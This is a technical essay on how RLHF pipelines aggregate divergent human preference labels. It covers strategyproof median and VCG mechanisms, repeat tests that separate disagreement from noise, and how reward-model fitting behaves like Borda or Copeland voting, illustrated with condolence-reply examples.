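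Earlier research favored single bonuses, but it assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. The newer assumption seems more realistic because annotators can be a little more or less careful. The proofs and simulations show how fast the shortfall shrinks, but they don't give the right payment for a particular job. They suggest that a company that already repeats items should pay for each match instead of setting a pass mark.

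### Exaggerating to steer the model

Annotators who care about what the model will do may accept lower pay to influence it. They can exaggerate a preference over a series of choices, though not in a single choice between two responses. If an annotator answers sincerely and chooses religious replies 60 times in 100, a reward model fitted only to her labels scores those replies 0.41 higher than the alternatives. If she exaggerates and chooses them 99 times in 100, the difference is 4.6.

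Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their setup, each labeler weights features of a response, such as warmth or detail, by how much they care about them, and wants the trained model to score well on those weights. Labelers can answer honestly or as someone with different weights would. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

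Existing methods fail this test. In a simple case adapted from the paper, Anna cares only about practical advice and Ben only about warmth. A mixed reply contains half a unit of each, and a blunt reply contains three-quarters of a unit of advice and no warmth. If both people answer honestly, the mixed reply is worth 0.5 to each of them, for a total of 1, and the blunt reply is worth 0.75 to Anna and nothing to Ben. A developer who maximizes the total picks the mixed reply. If Anna instead answers as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes advice, the mixed reply appears to be worth nothing to her. Its total falls to 0.5, so the developer picks the blunt reply. This raises Anna's actual benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces Ben's from 0.5 to zero.

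Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that complete protection against this is very expensive. In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of labelers. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, by which any strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must let one voter decide everything. (If the rule can use chance, it may also draw the dictator by lot or choose between two options fixed in advance.)

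Suppose one of 100 labelers is the dictator. His favorite response is worth 1 to him and nothing to the other 99. His second choice is worth almost 1 to him and 1 to everyone else. The method picks his favorite, for a total benefit of 1, when his second choice would have given nearly 100. Real disagreements will rarely be this lopsided, but the result rules out a method that is both strategyproof and close to the best outcome for every possible set of preferences.

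### Replacing the mean with a median

Restricting the problem makes a better result possible. Suppose five annotators say, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much a chatbot should mention religion when it consoles someone. Their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, with a mean of 4.2 and a median of 4. If the annotator who wants 7 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 4.8, closer to her 7. The median stays at 4 for any answer she gives of 4 or more, and a lower answer moves it further from 7. If the median is used, she can't improve the result for herself by lying, though exaggerating wouldn't make it worse for her.

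The algorithm that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose extends this idea to many features:

1. It estimates each labeler's weights separately from that person's labels, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labelers.
3. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians within the margins of error.

Because the weights are estimated with error, labelers can still gain something by misreporting. The possible gain shrinks as each person labels more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the full range of what the model might do.

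The guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each feature independently. That may be plausible for warmth and mentions of religion, but a chatbot can't become much more detailed without also writing longer answers. Links like this between features would let labelers use tricks like Anna's, which worked because she could trade warmth against advice.

The algorithm can also give up some overall benefit. With d features, k labelers and n labels from each, the upper limit on the loss grows roughly with

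√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term shrinks as the developer adds labelers, but the second grows. Doubling the number of labelers while keeping the second term constant requires four times as many labels from each person, or eight times as many in total. Someone who labels a few dozen comparisons, as the typical Community Alignment annotator did, gives the algorithm little data.

The first term also depends on the median approaching the mean as more people join, which may not happen when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators mildly dislike religious language, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 strongly want it, with a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34, but the median is −0.1, and recruiting more people in the same proportions won't change either figure. The algorithm would minimize religious language even though the total benefit would be greater with it. Using the median to stop a minority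 from exaggerating how strongly it feels therefore also means ignoring sincere strong feelings.

### Charging people for their influence

Payments could instead make exaggeration expensive. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers annotators who report probabilities, such as 60 percent for response A and 40 for B. In its example, one annotator holds that view and all the others favor B by 80 to 20. The developer takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each response, 20 percent for A and 40 for B, and rescales them to add up to 100. The result is one-third for A and two-thirds for B. If the lone annotator instead claims about 87 percent for A and 13 for B, the result becomes 60 to 40, which is her real opinion.

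To prevent this, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges people for the harm their participation does to others. The developer chooses the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. It then charges each annotator the others' total distance from that result, minus the smallest total they could have had without her.

The arithmetic is easiest with squared distances, which make the chosen result the mean. If three annotators give A probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the result is 0.33. For the annotator who reported 0.6, the squared distance between the result and her opinion is 0.071 and her charge is 0.036, for a total of 0.107. If she reports 1 instead, the result rises to 0.47. The squared distance falls to 0.018, but her charge rises to 0.142, so the total rises to 0.160. Her total is lowest when she reports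 her honest opinion.

However, even when everyone is honest, the dissenter pays 0.036 and the other two pay 0.009 each. She pays four times as much because her presence moves the result further from what the others want. A developer trying to recruit people with unusual opinions would therefore charge them the most for those opinions. A higher base wage could offset this, but only if the developer set it without looking at their answers.

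The mechanism also assumes that people can weigh money against how far the result is from their own preference, and that someone can collect the charges. Park and colleagues suggest that governments might use taxes or companies might use negative payments, but acknowledge that most RLHF systems have no such charges. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications, which is one reason they turned to the median.

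### Who would bother to manipulate?

Neither paper on strategic reporting documents annotators who manipulated a language model. Park and colleagues point to online ratings, where users may give extreme scores to move an average, but offer no data. Paid annotators have little reason to do the same. They rarely know how the developer will combine their labels or which model the labels will train, and they may never use that model. They would gain almost nothing from changing its behavior, and they could lose their job over a suspicious pattern of answers. Most of them are much more tempted to save time and to match the developer's expectations.

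There are exceptions. An annotator with strong political convictions can favor one side at every opportunity without knowing the aggregation rule. A single annotator can also have considerable influence. For example, about 20 people supplied most of Anthropic's early data, roughly 4 percent each.

Organized users have more to gain. A political campaign can see how a chatbot answers questions about its candidate, and a company can see whether the chatbot recommends its products. Rating is free, and nobody's job depends on it. Suppose 10,000 people see an answer about a disputed election, and 200 rate it, 120 up and 80 down. If a campaign gets 100 supporters to press thumbs-down, the share of positive ratings falls from 60 to 40 percent.

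A median offers little protection if the campaign can create unlimited accounts. Asking a random sample of users would work better, because only about 1 percent of those asked would be among the 100 supporters. The developer would still have to detect fake accounts, or the campaign could create more to increase its share of the sample.

Public panels with real authority may face the most serious problem. Unlike ordinary annotators, their members have a reason to exaggerate, because they know their answers will decide what the model does. Putting the decision as a single yes-or-no question, settled by majority vote, can remove much of that reason. If the question is whether a chatbot may quote a verse containing a slur, for example, no member can gain by voting against their real preference. With three or more policies to choose from, members may gain by voting for something other than their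 favorite to block the one they like least.

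## Telling disagreement from error

Even when annotators answer honestly, a 60–40 split between the secular and the religious reply can mean either that every annotator is torn between the two or that annotators firmly disagree with each other. The pooled labels look the same in both cases. Some of the 40 percent may also have misread the question or clicked the wrong button.

The developer has to find out why the labels are split before choosing a rule for combining them, because each cause calls for a different response. If everyone is torn between the two replies, either will do. If people are firmly divided, the chatbot might ask users what they want. If the labels are mistakes, the developer should correct them.

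### Asking the same people twice

Developers can repeat comparisons to catch careless annotators. If they wait some days before asking again, they can also tell whether a split in the answers comes from individuals who are each torn or from a group whose members firmly disagree. Someone who is torn 60–40 gives the same answer both times with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, while someone with a firm preference always repeats her answer.

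Measuring agreement between different people can't replace this test, because two people drawn at random agree 52 percent of the time in either case. The sign of a real division is that people agree with their own earlier answers more often than with other people's.

Actual results tend to fall between these extremes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot replies that drew on stored information about them with replies that didn't. Ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same reply 68 percent of the time. If everyone were equally unsure, each person would choose their preferred reply about 80 percent of the time. The true figure may be higher, because participants could also answer "about the same," and switching to that answer counted as a change.

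Participants repeated 74 percent of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59 percent of those they had called "slightly better." The researchers therefore used only the stronger preferences to test their models. However, a gap this size could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

Two answers per person aren't always enough to tell disagreement from error. If 76 percent of people repeat their first answer, half may be torn and half firm, or everyone may have a favorite and pick it 86 percent of the time. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs many more answers from each person.

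Other studies show different mixtures of stable disagreement and wavering. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had five annotators each score 60 images a second time. Their scores correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier scores and at 0.67 with other people's. Much of the difference between people would therefore have appeared even if one person had scored the images twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again later in reverse order. Their own ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, while different people's ratings of meaning correlated at just 0.45, which looks more like stable disagreement.

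An unstable answer can still contain information. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who segmented three Sumerian myths three times over several months, each time giving every segment a narrative function such as "disruption" or "return." The segment boundaries stayed mostly the same, but the labels changed a lot, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had invented the categories. In two of the myths, the expert often moved a function one step earlier or later rather than at random.

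Language models doing the same task repeated their labels far more reliably, with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85, though their runs were almost back to back. An annotator who secretly gives the work to a chatbot might therefore easily pass a repeat test.

### What the data must contain

A dataset needs annotator identifiers to match a person's two answers to the same comparison. It also needs repeated comparisons, far enough apart that people don't just remember their first answer. Reversing the order of the responses the second time identifies people who always pick the one on the left.

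Each comparison needs many annotators to show how large a split is, and the same annotators should also judge related prompts. Suppose 40 percent choose the religious reply to a prompt about a death, and 40 percent choose the religious reply to one about a marriage. About 16 percent will choose the religious reply both times if the choices are unrelated, but 40 percent will if the two groups are the same people. A high overlap can reveal a conviction even if nobody answers the same question twice.

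Few datasets meet these requirements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used ones rarely have the same person rate the same output more than once. They suggest repeating a small subset of items. Repeating five comparisons in every 100 adds about 5 percent to the cost of labeling.

### From error to information

Researchers in language processing spent decades trying to remove disagreement from their data. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank trace how this changed. Before the 1990s, specialists labeled data for narrow tasks, such as finding names in a text, and differences between their labels counted as errors. Crowdsourcing later brought in many more people and more subjective tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and researchers began to find that disagreement could improve their models.

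*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the current term, "human label variation", for genuine disagreement, subjectivity and cases where more than one answer is plausible. Xu and colleagues have since argued that developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself because it reflects the plurality of human values.

Annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of examples in an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Pure annotation error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases. A developer who treats all disagreement as error would therefore be wrong most of the time, but preserving all of it would also keep the mistakes.

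For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. They later reviewed their own explanations and one another's. Annotators found errors in their own work on 188 of the 500 items and rejected someone else's on 258. An annotator who rejects her own answer has probably made a mistake. In a dispute about values, rejection by others is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the others may have different values.

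### Five sources of disagreement

The grieving user wrote only, "I'm struggling with a loss." Annotators could differ over the replies for at least five reasons.

| Source | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator clicks the wrong reply | Show her the answer and ask if she stands by it; include some pairs of identical responses to see if she notices |
| Ambiguous prompt | One annotator imagines a death, another a lost job | Add the missing detail and see if the split narrows |
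| Unformed opinion | An annotator has never considered how a chatbot should console people | Ask again later, reword the question and offer "no preference" as an answer |
| Different reading of the instructions | "Helpful" means comforting to one annotator and practical to another | Ask what the word meant to them, then define it and repeat the question |
| Different values | One annotator thinks condolences should include prayer, another doesn't | See if the preference survives the other tests and fits the person's answers to related prompts |

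The repeat test can't detect different readings of the instructions. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently. Agreement between annotators doesn't rule out a misreading either, because they may all have misunderstood the guidelines in the same way. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) makes this point and also distinguishes hard items from ambiguous ones. Skilled annotators make fewer errors than others on some hard items but have just as much trouble with ambiguous ones.

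The developer has to recheck the majority's answers as well as the dissenters'. Suppose 100 people split 60–40, and a quarter of each side would change their answers if asked again. If the developer rechecks everyone and drops those who change, 45 and 30 people remain, which is still a 60–40 split. If it rechecks only the 40 dissenters, 60 and 30 remain, and the majority appears to have grown to 67 percent.

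### Answers without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have worked hard on combining preferences but have neglected to check whether the answers they collect are preferences at all. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

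Other people weigh real considerations but form a preference only when asked, so their answers depend on what the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate." Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They worry more about contested judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

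In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs of scores that the same person gave to identical or very similar exchanges, 136 differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the exchanges were identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

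The researchers classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as errors in doing the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. Because these shares cover only inconsistent cases, they don't show that most of PRISM's scores are non-attitudes. The classification also relied on content, so an unstable score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because nobody has much reason to care about greetings. The finding that inconsistencies on generic content were all non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

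Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence on wording from PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17 percent of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another 0.

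The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed on 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency pushes judgments in a permissive direction instead of canceling out. But the scale may cause part of this pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't differ from herself by 15 points, so a harsh rater will look consistent even if she gives each prompt little thought. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore remove a more lenient view of harm. The researchers haven't tested whether such filtering improves a reward model.

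One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is that existing methods can treat wavering as a weak preference. If someone chooses A in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that. The researchers agree, but reply that a noise model doesn't distinguish a weak preference from a reaction to wording or order. Inattention is another possible explanation, but they found that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits did little to predict who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different groups.

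### Values or noise?

If disagreement reflects values, annotators' traits should help predict it. Li and colleagues recorded their annotators' demographics, moral views, empathy and experience of online abuse. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27 percent of the variation in harm ratings. The annotators' traits explained 2.3 percent on their own, and 6.9 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings, while men and more educated or liberal people gave lower ones.

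The figures for traits are small partly because the prompts ranged from harmless to extreme, so much of the variation had to come from the prompts. Still, these traits leave most of the disagreement about any given prompt unexplained. The rest could come from values the survey didn't measure, differences in how people used the scale, or carelessness. Each person rated each prompt only once, so the data can't fully separate these explanations.

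Li and colleagues also found that AI safety models predicted ratings better when adapted to individual annotators. Random noise wouldn't produce this improvement, so people must differ in some stable way. Part of the gain may come from learning that a particular person rates everything high.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for clues in the words that annotators highlighted. They analyzed HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The workers disagreed on 950 of the test posts, and for 43 percent of those they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

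The workers had also marked the words that justified their labels. In 58 percent of the pairs who disagreed about "hateful" and "offensive," both workers had marked more than half of the words that either had marked, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same content but drew the line between offense and hatred in different places. The overlap is weaker evidence that they understood the content the same way, since two people can mark the same slur while only one of them realizes the writer is quoting someone else.

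Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post can't separate different thresholds from noise, because a two-to-one split may mean that one person misread the post. Suppose everyone considers a post offensive but not hateful, and each annotator mistakenly labels it hateful 10 percent of the time. Three annotators will disagree 27 percent of the time. If opinion is instead divided 60 to 40, three annotators will all agree 28 percent of the time. With 100 annotators, about ten would dissent on the first post and about 40 on the second. The developer could then see how much the two posts differ in dissent, but would still need to ask annotators again or have them explain their labels to learn the cause.

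### What a forced choice leaves out

Some apparent disagreements arise because annotators have to choose a single best response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysians accept as many of three AI responses as they wanted and asked them to explain each decision. Three people judged each of 107 prompts. In 70 percent of these judgments, the participant accepted more than one response. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

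Chua and colleagues put more weight on their finding that, on 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more judges. They describe the responses that a single-winner rule would discard as a hidden consensus. But judges accepted 65 percent of all responses, and if they had done so at random, the same would have been true of about 80 percent of prompts. The 79 percent figure therefore reflects how readily judges accepted responses and is not evidence that they agreed about which ones were acceptable.

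The study still shows a weakness of forced choice. Two annotators who pick different winners may each accept the other's choice. Of the 40 people who preferred the religious reply, perhaps 35 would also have accepted the secular one, or perhaps none would. A developer could find out by asking annotators whether both replies are acceptable.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) lists several other limitations of bare comparisons. They don't record why someone chose a response, so an annotator who picked the secular reply may have done so because it was shorter. They also don't record how strongly someone prefers a response, which matters for reward models that represent the strength of preferences. They mix personal taste with views about the public good. A religious annotator might want a prayer for herself but think a chatbot shouldn't offer one to strangers.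 Finally, annotators can't use a comparison to ask for something that neither response contains.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted facts that others might find unpopular. Many attached conditions, for example that a chatbot shouldn't sound human "unless otherwise asked." Two people with that view could choose opposite responses if only one assumed the user had asked for a human tone.

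Written explanations can also reveal disagreement behind identical answers. In LiveNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83 percent of responses. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) concludes that much of the variation came from differences between people with clear opinions rather than from individuals being unsure. This conclusion is only partly secure, because someone with a clear opinion today may choose differently next week. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found from the explanations that, in about 13 percent of the dataset, people gave the same label but understood the text differently.

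Explanations take time to write, and people may invent a reason after choosing. Someone also has to interpret the explanations. When two people independently sorted a sample of the PRISM statements by the values they expressed, their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was only 0.49, partly because they understood categories such as "helpful" differently. A developer could reduce this work by asking people on both sides for explanations only where annotators are closely divided.

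Annotators could also discuss their reasons. *The Consensus Trap*, a review by Munir and colleagues, reports that disagreement about hate speech can reach 71 percent in conflict zones, and that discussion among local experts can resolve it by supplying context that a label leaves out. But people may give in to a confident majority, so the developer should keep each person's answers from before and after the discussion.

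## What a single reward model does with divergent answers

Even when developers know that a 60–40 split reflects people's values, they usually fit a reward model that gives each reply one score, regardless of who reads it. Many also remove divided comparisons beforehand or replace the labels with a majority vote. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. Together these steps can turn a close split into nearly uniform behavior.

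### Removing the comparisons that divide people

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings of each pair of responses, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no zero. They kept the three most similar ratings for each pair. They dropped a pair if any annotator said that neither response was valid, or if those three ratings were more than 2 points apart. They then averaged the three ratings and rounded the result. Pairs that came out at 0 stayed in the published data, but the team didn't train reward models on them.

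Suppose 60 percent of annotators rate a secular condolence 2 points better than a religious one, and 40 percent rate it 2 points worse. With three annotators per comparison, all three agree only 28 percent of the time, so the procedure drops the other 72 percent of comparisons. With five, at least three always agree, so the procedure keeps every comparison but deletes the dissenting ratings. Every comparison then looks unanimous, with 68 percent favoring the secular reply and 32 percent the religious one. Hiring more annotators per comparison therefore keeps more comparisons but still hides the disagreement within them.

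The finished dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of annotator agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues credit strict hiring and quality control as well as the filtering. Because they calculated the figure after discarding outliers, it doesn't show how far the annotators originally agreed. NVIDIA had filtered an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, in the same way.

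Other developers keep comparisons on which annotators disagree but reduce each one to a single majority label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects do this and treat the size of the majority as noise. Such choices can change which reply wins, even though they look like minor details of data processing.

### One score ranks replies by their average win rate

Suppose 100 annotators compare three replies to the grieving user: the secular one, the religious one, and the general one, which offers sympathy and invites the user to say more. Fifty-five rank them secular, general, religious. The other 45 rank them general, religious, secular.

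The secular reply beats each of the others by 55 to 45, and the general reply beats the religious one by 100 to 0. A reply's Borda score is its average share of the votes against the other candidates:

| Reply | Against secular | Against general | Against religious | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| General | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| Religious | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

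The general reply has the highest Borda score, even though 55 of the 100 annotators prefer the secular one to it. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the replies in the same order as their Borda scores if it can give each reply any score and annotators compare every pair equally often.

The proof is short. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of annotators who prefer reply y to reply z. Raising the score r(y) slightly changes the loss on that pair in proportion to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), which is the gap between the predicted share and the actual one. At the lowest loss, these gaps must cancel out for each reply, because otherwise the fit could still improve by moving r(y). Therefore

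average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

The right side is the Borda score. (Counting each reply's comparison with itself as a tie changes both sides by the same amount for every reply.) The left side increases with r(y), so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this identity in 1929 while working on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied it to RLHF, where the labels depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the annotator was.

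For the three condolences, the fitted scores are about 0 for the secular reply, 0.53 for the general one and −0.99 for the religious one. The model predicts that 63 percent of people prefer the general reply to the secular one, but only 45 percent do, and that 82 percent prefer it to the religious one, but everyone does. Three scores can't reproduce all three percentages, so the fit matches each reply's average win rate but not the individual comparisons.

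If the developer removes the religious reply, which nobody ranked first, from the candidates, the secular reply wins by 55 to 45, with a lead of 0.20. Including the religious reply had changed which of the other two came out ahead.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an even smaller example with colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes out on top although three of the five people like blue best.

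Training the chatbot then magnifies the gaps between the scores, and a larger β magnifies them more. If the three replies start out equally likely and β = 1, the trained chatbot gives the general reply 55 percent of the time, the secular one 33 percent and the religious one 12 percent. With β = 5, it gives the general reply 93 percent of the time, the secular one 7 percent and the religious one almost never, even though most of the annotators ranked the secular reply first.

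### Majority votes change the winner

If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, the secular reply's 55 percent becomes 100 percent and its opponents' 45 percent becomes zero. The proof still applies, but a reply's average win rate is now the share of opponents it beats by majority. The scores therefore rank replies by the number of majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. The secular reply comes first with two wins, followed by the general reply with one and the religious reply with none.

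When labels are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises, so the fit never settles. Developers can add a penalty for large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the scores still follow the average win rates with such a penalty. However, the size of the secular reply's lead then depends on the penalty instead of on how many people preferred it. At β = 5, a lead of 1 point over the general reply would give the secular reply more than 99 percent of the output.

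The same 100 people can therefore produce very different chatbots:

| Labels and candidates | Leading reply | Its share of the output at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every label, three replies | General | 93% |
| Every label, no religious reply | Secular | 73% |
| Majority votes, three replies | Secular | Over 99% |

The Copeland result assumes that each panel's majority vote matches the majority of the whole population, but small panels' votes often don't. With five annotators per comparison, a reply that 55 percent of people prefer wins the vote only about 59 percent of the time. Over many prompts with this split, the secular reply's average win rate would be 0.59 and the general reply's 0.70, so the general reply would still lead. The secular reply overtakes it only when each panel has about 19 or more members. A developer who changes the panel size to save money may therefore change the winner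 unintentionally.

A majority label is also the same whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. A reward model trained on individual labels can at least learn which preferences are nearly universal.

### Several wordings of one answer

A reply's Borda score depends on the replies it is compared with, and therefore on how many versions of each answer the model wrote. Suppose the candidates include nine wordings of the secular reply, and annotators split evenly between any two of them. Each secular wording then has a Borda score of 0.51, and the general reply has 0.505. The secular answer moves into first place, even though nobody's opinion of the three answers has changed. With fewer than eight wordings, the general reply would still win.

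Social choice theorists call such candidates clones, and Conitzer and colleagues write that the Borda rule "badly violates" independence of clones. The problem matters more for chatbots than for elections because a language model that answers the same prompt several times often paraphrases itself. Developers can delete exact copies, but they may not notice when two differently worded replies give the same advice.

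Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit with a penalty on large scores is sensitive to near-duplicate replies, or clones. Their solution gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. If the nine secular wordings shared the weight of a single reply, the general reply would lead again. The researchers also tested both methods on a single prompt, using language models to write and annotate the replies. Adding clones changed the standard method's scores much more than the weighted method's. A test this small, with artificial annotators, can illustrate the theorem but doesn't show how much clones distort real training data.

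The weighting needs a measure of similarity, but answers with very different texts can also cause trouble. Under Conitzer and colleagues' strict definition, two candidates are clones if nobody ranks a third one between them. The general and religious condolences are clones here because every annotator ranks the secular reply either above both or below both. A method that compares texts would treat them as separate answers because their wording is so different.

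### When a unanimous preference loses

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give each reply any score. Real reward models score replies from features of the text, so changing one reply's score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied linear rewards, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that such a model can rank one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The proof covers Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of other methods that penalize disagreements with the labels.

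An example adapted from their construction uses two features, sympathy and practical advice. Sixty annotators value both equally. The other 40 dislike expressions of sympathy and don't care about advice. They compare three replies:

| Reply | Units of sympathy | Units of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 |
| Short | 1 | 0 |

The 60 people rank these replies long, medium, short, and the 40 rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 60–40 in favor of the longer reply, so the best fit spaces the three scores equally, 0.27 apart. The medium reply has one more unit of sympathy and one more of advice than the short reply, while the long reply has only one more unit of sympathy than the medium. Since both steps add 0.27, the model assigns no value to advice, although 60 people want it and nobody objects to it.

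Now the chatbot writes a new reply with half a unit of sympathy and one unit of advice. All 100 annotators would prefer it to the short reply, the 60 because it contains more of what they value in total and the 40 because it contains less sympathy. But the reward model scores the new reply 0.14 and the short reply 0.27.

In this example the annotators never compared the two replies. Ge and colleagues show that the same reversal can happen even if they did, when the replies are so similar that their comparison barely affects the fit. They also prove that taking majority votes doesn't solve the problem, because any linear method that uses only the winner of each vote can fail. They found a linear method that respects both unanimous preferences and any consistent majority ranking, but unlike ordinary training, it doesn't minimize a loss.

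A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help either. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and to small neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters have suitable limits. The paper attributes the failure to a limited "budget" for score differences. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score difference in either direction increases the loss, which keeps all the differences small. The model uses its budget on common comparisons between very different replies and may get a rare comparison between similar ones wrong.

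Better data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, unanimity holds if the comparisons cover every combination of features evenly and the two replies in every pair are the same distance apart. Real datasets are far less even than this, and the learned reward can still contradict a consistent majority ranking under these conditions. The result gives developers a reason to choose candidate replies for the differences between them instead of using whatever the model writes.

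These theorems show that failures are possible, but not how common they are. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, since developers often train the features along with the weights. Unanimous preferences also become rarer as the number of annotators grows. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the problem more serious when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because these can easily all favor the same reply.

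Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, let each reply's score depart from the linear formula by a small correction and look for the smallest corrections that respect unanimous and majority preferences. These corrections can't be calculated for replies outside the data, so their practical method uses them only during fitting and scores new replies with the linear part. On *Machine Deliberation*, a dataset of real preferences, this method violated about 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear fit. Some of the ordinary fit's errors are therefore avoidable, at least for linear rewards, but the experiment provides little evidence about large reward models. Nasipuri and colleagues also identify an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

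### How strongly people feel

Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so the reply that wins most of them can be the less valuable one. Suppose 60 percent of users mildly prefer the secular condolence, which is worth 0.4 to them, and the other 40 percent strongly prefer the religious one, which is worth 1 to them. Each group gets no value from the other reply. The secular reply wins most comparisons, but its average value across all users is 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the religious reply.

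Whether the labels reveal this depends on how people choose. If each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, they prefer one reply with probability σ(η · difference in worth), where η measures how reliably people pick what they value more. (η is unrelated to β, the strength of training.) If η is 5, people with the mild preference choose the secular reply 88 percent of the time, and the others choose the religious reply 99 percent of the time. The secular reply wins about 53 percent of the comparisons, so the developer trains the chatbot to write the less valuable reply.

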